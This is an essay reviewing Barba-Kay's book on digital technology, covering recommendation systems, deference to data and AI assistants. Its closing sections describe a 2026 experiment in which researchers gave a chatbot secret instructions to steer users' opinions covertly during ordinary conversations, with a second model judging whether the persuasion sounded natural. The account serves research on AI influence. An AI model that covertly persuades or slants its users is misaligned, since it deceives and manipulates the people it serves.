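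In the European surveys, parents in the south still see their children far more often than those in the north, in keeping with old regional customs. Arpino and colleagues found no such pattern in digital contact. Frequent texting was most common in Spain, the Netherlands and Cyprus, and rare in Greece, Portugal and Bulgaria. Family custom has survived the smartphone so far. Both findings together are roughly what one would expect if Barba-Kay were right about digital life and wrong, or at least early, about the rest of life. Differences in older people's digital access and skills could also explain some of the pattern in texting.

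The replacement of culture is also Barba-Kay's answer to the complaint that this chapter does not belong in the book. The reviewer for *Theological Librarianship* accepts that the introduction links politics to the main argument, but calls the chapter an outlier whose ideas hardly appear in the others. The reviewer thinks a separate book would have let Barba-Kay treat politics properly and left more room in this one for mind, will and religion. In his blog post, Barba-Kay connects the chapter to the rest of the book by arguing that media that reward individual choice weaken institutions and authority, and with them the customs that used to shape people. Design then shapes people instead, which links the chapter to his idea of a natural technology.

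The connection is sound and makes the chapter hard to remove. Without the chapter, the book would describe what happens to a person alone with a device but say little about the families and institutions that also form that person. The reviewer's complaint is fairer as a criticism of parts of the chapter than of the whole. The pages on community and shame directly concern how people become who they are, but the analysis of Trump's rhetoric could have appeared elsewhere, as an earlier version of it already had.

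## Recommendations, data and AI

The third chapter of *A Web of Our Own Making* is about people who reach one another through digital technology. Much of the fourth is about people who deal only with a system, which predicts what they want, counts what they do or answers their questions. Barba-Kay thinks the fourth chapter's three ideals, frictionlessness, obedience and perfection, underlie people's uses of digital technology and keep shaping their goals.

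A streaming service that starts the next episode automatically is a familiar example of frictionlessness, because viewers have to make a decision only if they want to stop. Barba-Kay thinks that people used to such ease come to think of reality as whatever is not virtual. Burton highlights his remark that people could once occasionally opt out of reality, for instance by taking drugs, but must now think about "how to opt in to it". Barba-Kay expects the contrast to make offline life mean more. The Public Discourse reviewer doubts this, because virtual reality is still young and hopes of heaven or of colonies on other planets suggest that many people would leave the present world for a good enough alternative.

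Google's search box is an example of obedience. It completes a query before the user has finished thinking of it, and Barba-Kay says it is meant to "put your own words in your mouth". A step counter is an example of perfection. The Public Discourse reviewer observes that a person who obsessively counted every step in the 1950s would have seemed psychotic, whereas today this is "self-care". Because the counter sets a target, a pleasant walk of nine thousand steps can feel unfinished.

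In a passage that appears in The European Conservative, Barba-Kay writes that if people associate perfection with divinity, digital technology will have a role "undeniably analogous to that of religion in other ages". Step counters are weak evidence for this, since someone can want to reach ten thousand steps without attaching any religious meaning to it. They better support the narrower claim that a number gives people a definite idea of doing better, which they may then prefer to vaguer ideas such as a good walk.

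### Choice architecture

Recommendation systems serve all three ideals, and Barba-Kay uses them to explain how a device could change what someone wants. His term is "choice architecture", the design of the options people see, which steers what they choose. Suppose a man who has just bought a flat watches a video about fixing a dripping tap. The system records that click, the clicks before and after it, how often he comes back and how long he stays. The next evening it offers him three more repair videos and one about a couple restoring a farmhouse in Portugal. He watches the farmhouse video for forty minutes, which the system also records. By spring he follows four such couples and tells a friend that he has always loved old houses, although the recommendations helped form that interest.

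Barba-Kay says, in a passage quoted by The Gospel Coalition's reviewer, that users feel "we are our own bosses every step of the way" while they follow routes that others have planned for them to spend time and money on. A supermarket also arranges options when it puts chocolate by the till, but a video service uses each choice a viewer makes to arrange the next. Nobody forces the viewer to click on anything, yet his viewing history reflects partly his tastes and partly what the service put in front of him.

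The story has at least three explanations, though. The man may always have liked old houses without knowing that there were videos about them, or the service may have taught him to like them. Or he may have no special liking for them and just watch whatever comes first. His clicks would look the same in each case. The American Affairs reviewer takes a sensible middle position, arguing that technology firms respond to a broad demand but create many of the particular demands they then satisfy. For example, people have always wanted amusement, but the reviewer says hardly anyone thought they needed fifteen-second videos about food.

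Barba-Kay writes that the more intuitive, invisible or "democratic" the terms of people's choices seem, the stronger the indication that people can no longer see how those terms are "utterly refashioning those very preferences". He is treating the feeling of being free as evidence of not being free. That cannot be right, because a reader browsing in a good public library also finds the arrangement natural and her choices her own. Feeling free is poor evidence either way, so he needs some other evidence to show that preferences have changed.

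### Deference to data

A recommendation still leaves the choice to the user. Barba-Kay thinks that people who defer to data give up that choice as well. He calls this a form of idolatry, because they revere something while wanting to forget that they made it, and he calls the underlying wish "a desire to obey ourselves writ large". A carver who bows to his own statue obeys only himself, since the statue cannot give commands. With data, somebody decided what to count, how to weigh it and what to leave out, yet the result looks impartial. Part of data's attraction is practical, since it is, as Barba-Kay observes, "straightforwardly actionable as the complexities of the world are not".

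The Gospel Coalition's reviewer illustrates the point with American football. A team has four attempts to advance ten yards. If it still needs two yards on the fourth attempt, the coach can kick the ball downfield to the other team or try for the two yards, but a failed try gives the opponents the ball where it lies. Analysts may recommend the try based on their models. The reviewer says that most coaches do not fully understand why, but a coach whose attempt fails can tell his critics that he followed the analytics, whereas if he had acted on a hunch, the failure would have been his own fault.

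Even before analytics, however, a coach who kicked on fourth down and lost was protected by custom, because he had done what coaches normally did. The model gives him a different excuse and quite possibly a better decision. Analysts built the model, so he isn't obeying himself in any ordinary sense, and Barba-Kay's phrase fits a whole society better than it fits one coach. The coach mainly wants protection from blame, which explains his deference at least as well as idolatry does.

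The reviewer then asks readers to apply the coach's logic to justice, war and medicine, where the worry is much more serious. Everyone in football agrees on what winning is, and teams play enough fourth downs to check the model against results. A judge deciding on bail can use a model to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, but no estimate settles how many people it is worth jailing to prevent one missed date. If the judge just follows the score, whoever set the threshold has answered that question, and the judge may not know who that was. The score then shields the judge from blame for a decision about values, for which somebody ought to be accountable.

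### The argument about AI

Barba-Kay's argument about AI concerns both obedience and this kind of deference. He begins by asking why digital assistants such as Siri and Alexa all seem to be female. In the American Affairs reviewer's account, he finds in them a male fantasy of a woman who is always there and never controlling. People give these products a personality because they enjoy being master, and the technical aim is "to make another person in our image" and then control that person. People then start to treat this image as "a model of human intelligence" and come to resemble it. He writes that clocks only get better at keeping time, whereas computers get better both at acting like human beings and at "getting human beings to act like computers".

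A job applicant who rewrites her CV for screening software shows how the last step might work. She cuts the year she spent on a fishing boat because the software has no category for it. After a few applications, she may start to think of it as a wasted year.

People could model themselves on a device they treat as a servant, even a kitchen speaker they talk down to, because they can give it orders and still trust its answers over their own. A pocket calculator carries out its user's commands, yet people who disagree with it about a sum assume that they are wrong. Chatbots combine this obedience and authority more fully than calculators do.

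Barba-Kay had just submitted his manuscript when ChatGPT appeared, so he was writing about assistants that mostly handled short commands. Some later developments fit his argument. The American Affairs reviewer describes a fast-growing market for "AI girlfriends", which was only beginning to emerge as Barba-Kay wrote, and cites a 2024 study from the Institute for Family Studies in which a quarter of young adults believed that chatbots could replace real-life romance, though this doesn't mean they wanted that to happen. But chatbots also weaken his argument, because they put less pressure on people to talk like a machine. Users of the early assistants had to learn which commands worked, while people can now write to a chatbot in rambling, ordinary sentences. If people are coming to think like computers, it is probably in subtler ways, such as treating a chatbot's neat list of pros and cons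 as a model of how to think something through.

### What AI can do and what people stop doing

Barba-Kay's most urgent concern about AI is that humans may lose control of its military uses, but in the long term he worries that people will redefine intelligence to match the artificial version. The Point's reviewer, writing in May 2024, explains the danger by saying that AI cannot judge, deliberate or contemplate. It cannot tell anyone whether to go to war, whom to marry or what God is, and people may learn to stop asking such questions.

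The claim that AI cannot judge or deliberate is hard to defend in 2026. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot work an argument into ordinary conversations. It had to recognize when it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion, and a second model assessed whether each mention sounded natural or forced. In an open argument, a chatbot changed many people's minds on a policy question. The researchers also used AI tools to help design and analyse the study. Most people would call at least some of this judgment. A defender of the claim could say that real judgment requires having something at stake, as a person does when choosing a spouse. That is a reasonable use of the word, but under that definition no performance could count as judging, so the claim is no longer about ability.

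The worry about what people stop doing for themselves remains, and it may even grow as AI improves. A driver who lets an app choose every route arrives on time, but because the app is good, she stops learning the streets and one day finds that she cannot cross her own city without it. Likewise, people would be more tempted to deliberate less about marriage if a chatbot gave them excellent advice than if it gave them silly advice. According to The Point's reviewer, Barba-Kay expects any such loss to come from people's own embrace of "robotic thinking", and does not expect robots to take over all intellectual work.

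There is little direct evidence yet of how far this has gone. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in the last week of September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. That is mildly reassuring, although a voter needs to ask only once, and the figures don't cover smaller judgments, such as how to word an apology.

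### The executive's letter

Barba-Kay gives the last word in his book to the imaginary skeptic of the final chapter. The Public Discourse reviewer notes that he presents the skeptic's reply as a real email from a Silicon Valley executive who had read the manuscript. The executive mocks him at length and offers him a job.

The executive argues mainly that people use the internet because it makes them happy. He concedes that they have never known what happiness is, but says they know they want a deal on nice things, some amusement, a sense of connection, a bit of attention and a life no worse than most of their neighbours'. He adds, "End of human predicament." He also calls the critics hypocrites for typing their complaints on a new iMac and delighting in a few retweets.

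Some critics of the internet can probably be fairly called hypocrites for still using it, but this doesn't make the thesis wrong, just as a smoker can be right about the harms of cigarettes. If friction works as Barba-Kay says, we should expect some critics to be unable to leave the internet.

Later in the letter, the executive says that people can bear suffering when they have an image of perfection to hold on to, and that his industry now supplies one. He asks whether "the highest end" is not to make the world more equal, free and productive, to improve health and to reduce suffering. The European Conservative's reviewer compares him to Dostoevsky's Grand Inquisitor and hears "the voice of the devil" in this passage. That seems too harsh a response to aims that include better health. The more serious problem is that the passage fits poorly with the rest of the letter, because the executive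 needs no highest end if giving people what they want is enough. If there is such an end, people may want things that lead away from it, and he has to show that his products do not encourage those wants.

Barba-Kay does not answer the letter, which adds to Witt's sense that the book is pessimistic. The Point's reviewer imagines him replying just "No".

### Formed wants and satisfied wants

A better reply, also in the book, is that the executive's products helped form the wants he claims to satisfy. Barba-Kay writes that digital technology captivates people's intentions by seeming to answer them, and then leads people "to reread our own intentions in the terms offered to us". A lonely woman might open an app that offers followers and, after a year, say that she wants more followers. The company could prove that it gave her what she wanted, but its evidence would come from someone who had learned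 to describe her loneliness in the app's terms.

Barba-Kay adds that the most vivid delights are "encounters rather than choices". If so, a company that measures only choices could satisfy every preference it records and still miss much of what people value most.

This reply needs care, because every want is formed by something. Parents and teachers form a child's love of reading, and nobody thinks less of it for that. Barba-Kay himself argues that tools have always formed people, so he can't condemn a want just because it was formed. The Public Discourse reviewer's objection about human nature also applies here, because to say that the lonely woman really wanted friends, Barba-Kay has to think that some wants are more truly hers than others.

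Evidence could at least show where a want came from. Researchers could randomly assign people to different recommendation systems for a year, then offer everyone the same unsorted menu. If the systems had only served existing tastes, the groups should choose alike. Different choices would mean that the systems had changed what people wanted, or at least what they were used to. Taking the product away is a weaker test. A want that fades after a month without the product might have come from it, but people also lose interest in things they loved long before they used it, and cravings that a product created can last for years.

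Researchers could also explain to users how a system had arranged their options and then ask whether they still wanted what they had chosen. If a user says she meant to watch for five minutes and wishes she had stopped, that is good evidence against the executive. A report of perfect contentment is harder to interpret, since Barba-Kay will suspect that the system formed the contentment too. He is then relying on a view about what is good for people, which no experiment on the origin of their wants could supply.

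### An experiment on hidden persuasion

The study by Velez and colleagues used random assignment to measure an influence that people were not supposed to notice. The researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used the service normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the topic could come up naturally. The other two groups used the same service without those instructions. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

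Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. The researchers also treated one survey question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a hypothetical vote. On that measure, the covert campaign shifted about 1 percentage point of votes and the open conversation shifted 21. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

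One reason for the small effect is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument. But people whose earlier conversations suggested more such chances had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few, and their views shifted no more. The influence was also partly noticeable, as the covert group rated the service as slightly more biased and was less willing to recommend it.

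The open conversation worked far better, even though people could easily tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. This suggests that influence isn't always strongest when people don't notice it. But in a smaller experiment in the same study, hidden influence also had an effect. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, and for half of them it had hidden instructions to be positive about social media. Those instructions moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and some of the effect remained three weeks later. A hidden slant seems to matter more when people are already discussing the subject.

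None of this tests formation by a medium, however, because everyone in the study used a chatbot. If months of using one changed how people look things up, make decisions or think of themselves, all three groups would have changed, and comparing them would not reveal it. The researchers also measured an opinion about one policy, whereas Barba-Kay is concerned with habits, desires and self-understanding, which might take years to change. To test his claim, a study would need a group without chatbots and would have to observe what both groups do when left to themselves.

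The study contains a little incidental evidence about choice architecture. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the argument, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. People could still talk about whatever they liked. Within three weeks, the share who had encountered the argument rose to 60 percent. The researchers estimate that this would have taken eleven weeks longer without the changes. The estimate is rough because they did not assign these features at random, but a few on-screen suggestions seem to have changed what people talked about much more easily than the hidden arguments changed what they thought.
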